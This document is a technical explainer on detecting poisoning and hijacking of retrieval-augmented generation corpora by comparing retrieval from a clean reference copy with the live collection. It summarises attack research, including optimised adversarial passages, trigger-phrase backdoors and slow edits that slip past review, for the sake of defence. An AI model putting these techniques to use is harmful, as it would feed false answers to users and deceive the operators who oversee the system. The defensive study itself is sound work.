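# Comparing Clean and Live Retrieval to Detect Hijacking in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

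## What the comparison tests and how retrieval is hijacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question with the help of documents fetched by a search step. The documents come from a collection, or corpus, such as a company's internal policies or a copy of Wikipedia, which the operator can change without retraining the model. Developers use RAG because a model's built-in knowledge ends at its training date and has gaps in specialist fields, and because a model without evidence may invent an answer. However, the answers then depend on the collection, so anyone who can add a document to it may be able to steer them.

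One check for such interference compares two versions of the collection. The clean corpus is a reference copy that the operator believes is free of attacker text. The live corpus is the collection the system currently searches. The operator runs the same questions, called probe queries, against both and looks for changes in the results. Interpreting a change requires knowing how a document gets from the corpus to the model.

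### From document to answer

Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and pass to a model. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations of a RAG system, with chunks of 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks shared 64 or 100 tokens, in case relevant information crossed a boundary. Search works on these chunks, so "document" below means whatever unit the system indexes.

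An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question comes in, the system embeds that too and gives every document a score:

score(q, d) = sim(E(q), E(d))

Here E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the query and the document, and sim is usually their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. A system that ranks documents this way is a dense retriever. Older retrievers such as BM25 score documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and some systems combine the two rankings. Many systems also add a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and each leading candidate together and reorders the list.

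The k highest-ranked documents in the final list, called the top-k, go into the model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Experiments typically use a k of five or ten. Lower-ranked documents do not enter the prompt, so they have no effect on the answer.

The score measures how close a text is to the question. It does not reflect whether the text is true, who wrote it, or whether it has official standing, unless the operator has added a separate check.

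### A planted policy

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions from internal documents, with k set to 3, and an employee asks how much they may spend per night on a hotel. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Rank | Clean corpus | Score | Live corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel FAQ | 0.81 | "Hotel spending limits: update" (planted) | 0.86 |
| 2 | Booking guide | 0.78 | Travel FAQ | 0.81 |
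| 3 | Travel policy, section 4 | 0.74 | Booking guide | 0.78 |
| 4 | Expense form notes | 0.66 | Travel policy, section 4 | 0.74 |

Section 4 of the travel policy sets the limit at $180. Its formal language makes it score lower than the more conversational FAQ and booking guide, but on the clean corpus it still ranks third, the last place that gets retrieved. The FAQ explains how to file a claim and the booking guide names approved websites; neither gives a limit. Someone then adds a page that gives the limit as $400. The new page ranks first and pushes the policy down to fourth, so the only limit the model receives is the false one.

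The planted page is a poisoned document, one that an attacker has inserted or altered to influence answers. Getting such a document into the top-k is called retrieval hijacking. In the comparison, the page appears as a new entrant, a document that is in the live top-k for a query but not in the clean top-k. The entry threshold for a query is the score of the last document in the clean top-k. Here it is 0.74, so the planted page had to score above that to enter.

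The real policy's text and score are unchanged, and an administrator who opened the file to check it would find nothing wrong. The damage is visible only in the ranking for this question and others like it. If k had been 4, the model would also have received the policy, and the outcome would have depended on which of the two conflicting figures it used.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes an experiment close to this example. It starts with 60 genuine policy rules, some of them rules of engagement, and adds up to 24 adversarial rules that mimic the genuine ones.

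The word "hijack" comes from *HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used it for planted text that carries instructions and diverts the model from the user's question altogether. The definition here is broader and includes planted text without instructions, such as the hotel page, which contains only a false statement in the style of the neighbouring pages.

### What the attacker can do

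The attacker assumed here can add documents to the corpus or edit existing ones, but cannot change the user's question, the retriever, the value of k or the language model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formalizes insertion but not editing. If D is the original collection and D_poi is the set of poisoned documents, the system searches D′ = D ∪ D_poi after the attack, with the retriever and generator unchanged. An edited document keeps its name while its text changes, so a comparison that matches documents by name alone would miss it.

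Many people have this much access to some corpus. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a new Wikipedia page and a fake patient's row in a medical database. Employees can usually write to their own company's document store. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) found that outsiders' forum posts could enter a real application's database and remain there, out of the moderators' sight, after the posters had deleted them from the forum. This persistence distinguishes poisoning from a malicious prompt typed by a single user. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can keep acting across queries and sessions.

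Researchers differ in what they assume the attacker knows and can access. Xian and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the retriever and see the embeddings it produces. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) consider a weaker attacker who cannot read the corpus, query the language model, or access the retriever. They also test an attacker who has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever. The attacker without access to the retriever did almost as well as the one with its parameters.

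### Being retrieved and being believed

*PoisonedRAG*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is the founding paper on attacks that steer a RAG system to a chosen answer. Earlier work had produced meaningless strings that retrievers ranked highly, but those strings could not make a model give a particular answer. Zou and colleagues observed that a planted text must both reach the top-k for the target question (the retrieval condition) and then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

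The main experiment used the corpus of Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, which holds 2,681,468 texts drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, assigned each a wrong target answer, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved the top five texts and passed them to Google's PaLM 2. Without an attack, it answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. With the planted texts, it gave the target answer to 97 percent, even when the attacker had no access to the retriever. On two larger corpora, of 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, the attack succeeded on 99 and 91 percent of questions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they judged the Natural Questions outputs by reading them, the success rate was 98 percent.

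The 500 planted texts make up less than 0.02 percent of the Natural Questions corpus. The millions of other texts offer little protection because a planted text only has to score high enough to be retrieved for one question, and most of the corpus has little to do with that question.

Zou and colleagues also ran weaker attacks on the same questions, which test the two conditions separately. Texts built only to be retrieved filled all five places for the target questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3 percent of the time. Texts from a method that ignored retrieval never reached the top five, and the attack succeeded on 2 percent of questions. Plain false passages, written to persuade but not to rank well, are more worrying for a defender. They took 48 percent of the places because they were about the right subject, and the attack succeeded on 69 percent of questions.

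Comparing retrieved documents tests only the retrieval condition. It would flag texts that filled every retrieved place but almost never changed the answer just as strongly as texts that did change it. Xian and colleagues also measure only retrieval, counting an attack as successful when the planted document is among the top two. Pereira and colleagues measured both stages. They found that exposure to poisoned text depended most on the retriever, the dataset and k, while the choice of language model and the composition of the knowledge bases had a major effect on whether the attack then succeeded. A change in retrieval is therefore a reason to check the answer, since the change alone doesn't show whether an attack succeeded.

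The 97 percent figure also comes from a set-up that favours the attacker. With five planted texts and five places to fill, the attacker can crowd out all other evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG is effective only when the retrieved poisoned texts outnumber those that contain the correct answer. Zou and colleagues also tested retrieval of fifty texts, about a tenth of them poisoned, and in one case the attack still succeeded 41 percent of the time. But the poisoned texts may still have outnumbered those with the correct answer, since most of the other forty-five may not have addressed the question. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, presents an attack that needs only one poisoned document, so a defender cannot count on seeing a cluster of new documents.

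Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many earlier attacks lose much of their effect once the system splits documents into chunks and reranks the candidates, although they also built an attack that survives both steps. Results from simple pipelines can therefore mislead, and the comparison should use the list that reaches the model after every stage of the pipeline in use.

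### A controlled test and a monitor

For a probe query q, R(q, C) is the top-k documents retrieved from the clean corpus and R(q, L) is the top-k from the live one, using the same retriever, settings and k. The new entrants are the documents in R(q, L) that are missing from R(q, C). If the live corpus is the clean one plus some additions, and the retriever scores each document independently of the rest, the additions can only push older documents down, so every new entrant must be one of the additions. BM25 does not meet the second condition because it computes word rarity over the whole collection, so additions also change the scores of older documents. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by freezing the word-rarity statistics at their clean-corpus values.

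This calculation has two different uses. One is a controlled test, in which the tester makes the live side by copying the clean corpus, planting documents in the copy and recording which ones were planted. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, run each query on an original corpus and again on the same corpus plus injected passages, keeping the answering model and its settings fixed. In its experiments, *RAGuard* (2026) labels every document as poisoned or clean, because a detection rate can't be computed without the labels. This kind of test shows whether a given type of planted document can get into the results. Sung and colleagues found that their planted documents reached the top ten for every query on one of their two collections, but they say explicitly that their test conditions are not estimates of how often real attacks occur.

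In monitoring, the live side is the current corpus, including any changes made since someone last vouched for it. Staff have added and revised pages, an automatic feed may have brought in thousands more, and one of the contributors may have been hostile, but the operator has no list of poisoned passages. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which tries to trace bad answers back to poisoned text, describes an operator who has full access to the corpus and can rebuild its index but does not know the attacker's template, trigger or strategy in advance.

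Ordinary growth of a collection also changes results. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) kept a question-answering system fixed and expanded the web text it could search sevenfold, without planting anything. To separate real changes from the model's normal variability, the study asked each question twice at each size. On 40 of 400 questions, the two answers agreed at each size, but the answer changed after the expansion. For one question, the system named the ship *The Devastator* both times before the expansion and *The Executor* both times after it. Most collections grow far less between checks, so this 10 percent rate should not be taken as typical. But the result shows that a stable change of answer cannot be treated as a sign of attack. Practitioners already run a similar comparison for ordinary maintenance. tianpan.co's *The RAG Freshness Problem* (2026) recommends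 comparing the top-k results for a fixed set of queries with a baseline every week to catch outdated embeddings. It gives the overlap in a healthy system as 85 to 95 percent, without citing a source.

So a good result in a controlled test does not carry over to monitoring. Suppose that a corpus has gained 2,000 documents since the last clean copy, four of them hostile, and that the probe queries turn up 200 new entrants, including all four. A tester with a list of the hostile documents would record four out of four, but an analyst without that list would have to read all 200, 196 of them harmless, without knowing that four are hostile. The tester also knew which questions the planted documents targeted and ran them. In a real attack, the attacker picks the questions, and a document aimed at a question that nobody probes produces no new entrant.

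A failed test is more informative, because if planted documents do not appear as new entrants even when the tester runs the questions they target, a monitor using the same retriever and settings is unlikely to catch similar ones.

Poisoned documents that were already in the collection when the clean copy was made appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. In a test, this leaves only the documents planted for the test. In monitoring, it helps the attacker, because a hostile document already in the operator's clean copy will never appear as a new entrant.

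## Building a clean corpus to compare against

The comparison works only if the clean copy is free of poison, because a poisoned document that is in both corpora doesn't show up as a difference. It can even flag the wrong document. Suppose the planted hotel page is in both corpora and an administrator later deletes it from the live one. Section 4 of the travel policy then climbs back to third place in the live results and appears as a new entrant, so the only alarm is about the genuine policy.

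A document in the clean corpus can escape detection only in results where it already appears, though. If it ranks ninth for a question in the clean corpus and later reaches the top three, because its author edited it or somebody deleted the pages above it, it still counts as a new entrant. So the operator mostly needs to vouch for the documents near the top of the results for the probe queries.

### Where the reference can come from

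The cheapest reference is a dated snapshot, a full copy of the corpus from one day. It costs little more than the storage, but a date is weak evidence that the contents were clean. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined the Wikipedia snapshots that developers use to build training datasets. Wikipedia publishes them on a known schedule, and although editors often revert vandalism within minutes, a bad edit that is live during copying stays in the snapshot permanently. From 18 months of edit records, the researchers estimated that a well-timed attacker could alter 6.5 percent of the articles in an English snapshot, and a median of 8.2 percent in the other languages they examined. They made no edits, and the estimate leaves out account bans and rate limits, which would lower it. An operator can reduce the risk by copying at unannounced times.

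Another option is to admit only documents from approved sources. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this on an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. A manifest listed every official document with its file name, source and hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. With planted passages that conflicted with the regulations, the assistant answered 42 percent of targeted questions correctly. A filter that pushed passages from unlisted files below the cut-off raised this to 86 percent. The filter did not check whether passages were true, so it would miss errors in approved sources and push down a genuine new regulation that was not yet listed.

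The labels that tie a document to its source also need protection. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a layered defence that scores documents partly by source, but they concede that their experiments tagged the planted documents as poisoned, which presumes the operator can already tell which documents the attacker supplied. A label should come from the authenticated channel through which a document arrived, since an attacker can write anything in a "source" field. Web domains can also change hands. In the image datasets that *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined, between 0.09 and 6.48 percent of the data came from domains whose registration had lapsed, many of which anyone could buy. The researchers checked two of the datasets for signs that an attacker had bought such domains and found none.

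The most trustworthy reference is a set of documents that people have read and approved, but reading is slow, so the set tends to be small. Research on poisoned training data suggests that a small set can be enough. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) notes that defences which rely on a clean base set can work even when that set is less than 1 percent the size of the full dataset, provided it is very pure. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences in which performance collapsed even when less than 1 percent of the base set was poisoned.

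Only part of this applies to retrieval. Purity matters because the comparison can't flag a bad document that is also in the reference, but one such document doesn't affect results on other subjects. Size matters much more than it does for training data. If staff review a random 1 percent of the corpus and use only that as the reference, nearly every document in a live top-k is missing from it and counts as a new entrant.

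A workable compromise is to take a full snapshot of the corpus and review only the passages that the probe queries retrieve from it. With 200 queries and 20 passages each, that is at most 4,000 passages, or about 130 hours of reading at two minutes per passage. If the system retrieves five passages per query, reviewing 20 leaves up to 15 reviewed passages to replace any that are deleted from the top five.

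| Reference | Why the operator trusts it | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | No known poison by that date | Whole corpus | Storage |
| Approved sources | Honest sources and genuine labels | Listed sources only | Keeping the list current |
| Reviewed set | People have read every document | Whatever they have read | Reading time |
| Snapshot with reviewed results | People have read the top results; the date covers the rest | Whole corpus | Reading time for the top results |

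None of these suits a system that searches the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* points out that the web has no trusted master copy and no curator who could spot malicious edits. An operator can save the pages the system fetched on a given day, but nobody can confirm that those pages were clean.

### What goes wrong with an old reference

An older snapshot is safer in one respect, because fewer attackers have had time to reach it. But legitimate changes to the live corpus accumulate after the snapshot is taken, and each one can look like interference when the two are compared. Cancellieri (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, found that monthly snapshots of a web collection had fewer documents in common the further apart they were taken.

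A technical collection can change a great deal in a year. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared the contents of ten software repositories in October 2024 and October 2025, using 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. LangChain's own repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the documents that helped to answer the questions fell from 50.9 to 24.8 percent. For one question about loading PDF files, LangChain supplied 92 percent of the relevant documents in 2024. A year later, the relevant documents were spread over six repositories, and LlamaIndex, a competitor, supplied the most. The newer collection still fully supported 202 of the 203 questions. An operator still using the 2024 copy as the clean corpus in 2025 would have seen one source displace another across many results, as would also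 happen in a hijacking campaign.

A clean corpus can also be wrong because its documents are out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance changed from one answer to another. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it a genuine but outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Qwen model abandoned 37 percent of its correct answers and a Llama model abandoned 30 percent. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 75 and 66 percent. These percentages are based on only about 50 questions per model. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right on its own after seeing a single outdated document. Because the documents were genuine, checking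 their sources and hashes would not have revealed the problem.

So the answers from a clean corpus are not always correct. If the clean corpus holds last year's guidance and the live corpus holds this year's, the correct update appears as a new entrant that changes the answer, just as the planted hotel page did. An operator who then restored the clean version would bring back the wrong answer.

Better metadata helps if it records the right dates. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, the answers changed little. When they stated explicitly when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The clean corpus should therefore record when each document was published, when it took effect and what replaced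 it. Rules that are not yet in force can also cause errors. In a test by He shortly before some real amendments took effect, an assistant that already had them in its index presented a future rule as current in one of its five answers.

### Freezing the texts and the settings

The operator first copies the source files, and the plain text that the indexer extracts from them, to storage that the corpus's contributors cannot write to. The operator also stores the manifest of hashes there, with one hash for each document and one for each chunk. In the building-regulations experiments, every attack ran on a separate copy of the index, and a script confirmed that the clean original never changed.

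Hashes are needed because embeddings are nearly blind to some edits. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, changed a US tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, and the embeddings of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Many embedding models average the representations of all the tokens in a text. If an edit changes t tokens out of n, and no token's representation moves by more than B, then

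‖E(d′) − E(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) · B

The bound depends on how many tokens change, not on how much money they represent. The proof treats the representations of unchanged tokens as fixed, although in a transformer they depend on neighbouring tokens. Still, the bound is consistent with measurements on 174 pairs of original and altered passages, where no edit moved the embedding enough to cross a detection threshold of 0.05. If an insider changed the hotel limit inside the real travel policy, the document's name and rank would stay almost the same, and only the hash would reveal the edit.

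A file's hash can change without an attack. In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reported that 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes. Similarly, saving a text document in a new format changes the file's hash but usually leaves the wording alone, so hashing the extracted text as well as the file separates format changes from changes in wording.

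Chunk boundaries need the same care. Kuissi and colleagues identify each chunk by its repository, its file path and the positions of its first and last bytes. Adding a sentence at the top of a file shifts every later position and may also move the chunk boundaries, so a dozen chunks can look new when the author wrote only one sentence. The operator should freeze the chunking software's version, the chunk length and the overlap, and keep whole documents so that staff can trace a "new" chunk to the actual change. The frozen copy should also include titles, access permissions and other metadata, since they can affect what the system embeds or who can retrieve it.

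A model's name is not enough to identify its version. The building-regulations system used an online language model called deepseek-v4-flash. On September 10, 2026, three days after He finished the indexing, the provider began serving a newer model under the same name. If a provider did this with an embedding model, an operator could unknowingly build the clean and live indexes with different versions. Running the embedding model locally from a saved file, as He did, avoids this problem.

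The search settings include the retrieval mode, the number of candidates, any reranker and the number of passages sent to the model. Large collections also use approximate search, which divides the vectors into cells and examines only the most promising ones, so the two result lists can differ even for the same documents. Mohanty and colleagues set the number of cells from the size of the corpus and fix the random seed used to build them. A fixed seed isn't enough for a comparison, because a live corpus that has grown would get different cells. Defining the cells once, from the clean corpus, and using them for both corpora removes that difference.

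### Rebuilding both indexes

With everything frozen, the operator builds both indexes from their texts by the same process. A production index often contains chunks embedded under older settings, so comparing it directly with a new clean index would mix changes in the documents with changes in the software. Rebuilding can be quick. On one workstation graphics card, Mohanty and colleagues embedded 5.2 million passages in 66 minutes and 8.8 million in 151 minutes, and building the search index took another two to five minutes.

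The clean side must exclude unapproved documents before indexing. Searching the live index and discarding results from unapproved files fails when the index also contains material derived from those files. The building-regulations assistant runs on LightRAG, which uses a language model to extract entities and relations from the documents and passes the resulting descriptions to the answering model along with the retrieved passages. To test this filtering, He indexed a genuine 2026 amendment, left it off the manifest, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The filter kept the amendment's passages out, but its wording still reached the model through the descriptions. The assistant answered 17 of the 20 questions correctly, compared with 3 when the index did not contain the amendment. Planted text also reached the model through the descriptions in two poisoned cases that He examined in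 detail.

The next step is to check that each stored vector belongs to the text filed beside it. Mohanty and colleagues re-embedded passages from their index and compared the results with the stored vectors. When they embedded the text alone, as the index had, the cosine similarity was 1.0000. When they added the titles, it fell to between 0.43 and 0.68 on longer passages, a much larger change than the $50,000 edit caused. If only one side of a comparison embedded titles, the rankings could change throughout without any change in the documents.

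They ran the text-only check at seven positions in each of three corpora, including the first and last records. They were worried about a file joined with one row too many or too few, which pairs every later vector with the wrong text. The resulting index "retrieves fluently and wrongly", with no error message. Seven positions are enough to catch a shift that runs to the end of the file, but they would probably miss scattered faults. If 1 percent of the vectors are wrong, seven random rows have about a 7 percent chance of including a wrong one (1 − 0.99⁷). A sample of 299 raises that to 95 percent and takes under a second to embed at 1,000 passages a second. To rule out even one bad vector, the operator would have to re-embed everything, which takes about 45 minutes for 2.7 million passages at that speed.

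The index that serves users also needs this check. Rebuilding the live side from its texts creates new vectors, so the comparison misses any faults or tampering in the production vectors, even though these problems still affect users.

### Refreshing the reference

If the clean corpus is never refreshed, the operator will eventually have to account for a year of legitimate changes to the live corpus. Replacing it with a copy of the live corpus every week lets in any poisoned document that goes unnoticed for a week. A compromise is to add documents to the clean corpus individually, with rules about who approves them and how long they wait.

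On approval, He recommends admitting every document, including official amendments, through an authenticated and logged process, and treating the right to add documents as a privileged role. The right to approve documents for the reference corpus should be separate from the right to publish in the live corpus, so that one compromised account cannot control both. Authentication shows who submitted a document, but it does not help against a dishonest insider. Patil notes that an employee with a valid key can change a figure and sign the result, and the digital signature will still pass a check. Patil's remedy includes flagging figures that change outside the usual schedule, such as a tax threshold that changes mid-year. Such a flag is a sensible reason to bring in a second reviewer, though Patil tested the schedule check on only eight cases.

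A waiting period gives other people time to notice a bad document. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day, and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release, would catch 90 percent of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute wait. This gain depends on Wikipedia's editors checking pages, so even a month's wait may do nothing for a document in a company archive that nobody reads. Waiting also leaves the reference out of date. If a corpus gains 100 documents a day and each waits two weeks, the reference always lacks about 1,400 legitimate documents, which may turn up as new entrants, and it still contains the outdated pages they replace. Urgent corrections need a faster route with closer review.

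A patient attacker can outlast any fixed waiting period. The attacker's document may do nothing conspicuous until a reviewer approves it, after which the comparison cannot reveal it. Or the attacker may make small edits that each look like an honest update. If the hotel limit rises by $10 every month, and each version enters the reference before the next one arrives, no single comparison shows more than a $10 change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* acknowledges the same weakness in its proposals, which depend on a curator who can recognise a malicious edit.

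Keeping the old references limits the damage. Ahmed and colleagues keep versioned snapshots and a changelog to repeat past evaluations, and an operator can use the same records to compare the live corpus with references of several ages. A poisoned document approved in March can still appear as a new entrant when compared with February's reference, even though a comparison with April's would miss it. Similarly, the hotel limit's slow climb is obvious when compared with a copy from the previous year. Comparisons with older references also flag many more legitimate changes, so they suit an occasional audit better than a weekly check. If an audit does find a poisoned document, the operator can use the approval log to see when it entered and which references to repair.

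## Choosing the queries to run

A comparison can reveal a poisoned document only if one of the queries retrieves it. Queries about annual leave, for example, would not retrieve the planted hotel page.

Suppose someone adds a document d, and let τ(q) be the entry threshold for a query q. The document reaches the top-k for the queries in the set

A(d) = {q : score(q, d) > τ(q)}

This set may contain a single question or most of the questions users ask, and the choice of probes depends on which case the operator is worried about.

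### What a poisoned document can target

The narrowest poison targets one question, as in *ToxicRAG* (2026), where each planted passage supports one wrong answer. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) measured how reliably such a passage can rank highly for its target query, using 50 real search queries and nine retrievers. For each query, they planted one passage in a corpus of 8.8 million. Every planted passage ranked first for its query on every retriever. Without the text added to raise its rank, the attacker's message never reached the top ten.

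To find this kind of poison, the operator has to run the target question or something close to it as a query. Attackers can't know exactly how a user will phrase the question, so they have a reason to make their passages match similar phrasings too. Nie and colleagues fitted their passages to several phrasings at once, which also makes the passages easier to find with a paraphrase.

Poison can also target a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight concepts, such as Harry Potter, and used half of the search queries about each to build poisoned passages, which they tested on the other half. For six of the nine retrievers, when ten of these passages were added to the corpus, at least one appeared in the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on average. A handful of varied questions about the topic would probably expose poison this broad. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) points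 out that attacks built from known topic queries may not reach queries with a different intent, so the questions should differ in purpose as well as wording.

A large probe set can still contain very few queries about a major topic in the corpus, which makes attacks on that topic easier to miss. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) screened new documents against stored queries on a mixed collection of finance and biomedical texts. Papers on COVID-19 made up a third of the documents, but only 50 of about 10,200 queries concerned them, and poisoned documents that targeted this subject could get past the screen.

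Totals across all topics can also hide the results for one topic. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (*Adversarial Hubness Detector*, 2026) tested a scanner that looks for documents retrieved unusually often. They put ten planted items that targeted particular topics in a collection with 15 harmless items that turned up for many different queries. When they scanned with queries on every topic, the ten most suspicious items were all harmless. When they restricted the queries to the targeted topic, the scanner found every planted item. So it is worth labelling probes by topic and examining each topic separately.

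The most broadly effective poisoned passages are retrieved for many unrelated queries, so almost any set of probes would expose them. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised passages on one set of questions and tested them on different questions. On Contriever, a popular open retriever, one passage reached the top 20 for 84 percent of test questions from Natural Questions. At least one of fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94 percent of questions about finance, in a different corpus.

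However, results on Contriever are a poor guide to other retrievers. On the other four that Zhong and colleagues compared, a single passage reached at most 2.4 percent of queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found Contriever unusually easy to attack. On most retrievers, their stronger attack needed 100 passages to reach 5 to 20 percent of varied, unseen queries.

### Poison that waits for a trigger

Some poisoned documents are retrieved only when the query contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. *RAG Security and Privacy* defines Q as the set of all possible queries, T as a set of trigger tokens, and Q_T as the subset of queries that contain a trigger. The attack is active only for queries in Q_T.

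The trigger may be something people type anyway. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) used names such as "Netflix" and "LeBron James", and built one passage for each that was meant to surface only when the query contained that name. In tests with Contriever, the passage failed to reach the top five results for between 0 and 10.7 percent of queries containing the name. The rest of the query could be about anything, so the operator can look for this poison by running a few questions that name each important person, product and company. At the highest failure rate, two independent queries with the right name have about a 99 percent chance of retrieving the passage at least once (1 − 0.107²).

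Other triggers are phrases that no ordinary user would type. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three agents, systems that use a language model to choose actions. One drove a simulated car, one answered questions and one handled health records, and each retrieved examples from a store of past cases. The researchers planted a few false cases and searched for a short phrase that would move any query containing it close to those cases, in an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. When the query contained the phrase, all the retrieved cases were planted ones in an average of 81.2 percent of tests. Without the phrase, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of only 0.74 percent, so a comparison that used ordinary queries would have found very little.

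### Where probes come from

The most natural source of queries is the query log, the record of what users have asked. A random sample from it matches real traffic, so it tends to find the poison that affects the most people. But the log has no questions about a policy that starts next month and few about rare emergencies. Reports of bad answers are also useful. *Needle-in-RAG* describes an operator who stores the query, the answer and the retrieved passages for each reported error. These queries make good probes because each has already led to a reported error. However, users report only the errors they notice, and an employee who reads that the hotel limit is $400 has little reason to complain.

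Logs also pose the greatest privacy risk, because people type their names, illnesses and disputes with their managers into these systems. An operator who builds a probe set from logs keeps those questions for months, shows them to reviewers, and may send them to an outside embedding provider. The obvious remedies reduce coverage. Removing names also removes the triggers that Chaudhari and colleagues used, so the operator should replace them with other names, such as those of products and public figures. Keeping only questions that several people have asked discards the rare ones, which an attacker may target with poison aimed at only a few questions.

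Staff can also list the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as those about payment details, drug doses and spending limits. An attacker is likely to target the same questions, and a single matching probe is enough to detect the attack. The list contains little personal data, but it is limited to the questions its writers thought of and the words they use. They may write "accommodation allowance" where an employee would type "hotel cap". The list also needs to be kept secret, because an attacker who has read it can target other questions. Secrecy matters less when a poisoned document targets many unrelated queries. Pathak and Sharma's screen caught all 24 simulated documents of this kind, even though the attacker's queries were completely separate from the defender's.

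Running several paraphrases of a question can catch planted pages that a single wording would miss. A planted page may rank third for one phrasing and sixth for another, so with k set to 3, only the first would retrieve it. A language model can easily produce paraphrases, but they tend to be complete, well-spelled sentences, while real users type fragments and make mistakes. Paraphrases of logged questions can also expose the private information in the log, and using an outside model to write them means sending it the original questions.

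The operator can also start from the documents added since the clean copy was made, and have a language model write questions that each one appears to answer. The three sources above all start from what somebody has asked or thought of asking, so this method has the best chance of finding poison that targets a single obscure question. In examples from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the planted text opens with the target question word for word, so the model is very unlikely to miss it.

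However, nearly every honest document will also rank well for questions written from its own text. If a corpus gains 100 documents a day and the model writes three questions for each, the operator has 300 more probes a day, most of which will produce a harmless new entrant. The questions also follow a document's visible subject, which may be unrelated to its trigger. Confidential documents shouldn't go to an outside model for this purpose, and a hostile document may contain instructions that interfere with how the model writes the questions.

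Test queries can also come from the document collection instead of from users. Habler and colleagues drew half of their scanner's 10,000 test queries from the embeddings of random documents and half from the centres of clusters of similar documents. This method covers parts of the collection that people rarely ask about and exposes no one's questions, but the queries reflect what the collection contains rather than what users want to know. Habler and colleagues say that detection depends on having representative queries, and their scanner can include real ones where they exist.

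### How many probes are enough

Let p be the share of the query distribution that a poisoned document affects. One randomly drawn probe misses the document with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the document affects one query in a thousand (p = 0.001), 1,000 probes have about a 63 percent chance of revealing it, and 3,000 have about a 95 percent chance.

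| Share of queries affected (p) | Probes for a 50% chance | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 | about 300,000 |

If an added document affects a small fraction p of queries, about 3/p random probes give a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If 1,000 random probes produce no new entrants, the operator can therefore be fairly confident that no added document affects more than about 0.3 percent of queries, but the probes would probably have missed a document that affects only 0.01 percent.

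The formula also helps check claims about exposure. Zhong and colleagues built passages that carried a conspiracy theory and concluded that users would see the message after two or three queries. Ten such passages reached 59.6 percent of queries, which gives an 84 percent chance of exposure after two queries and 93 percent after three. With one passage, which reached 11.7 percent, the chance after three queries is 31 percent.

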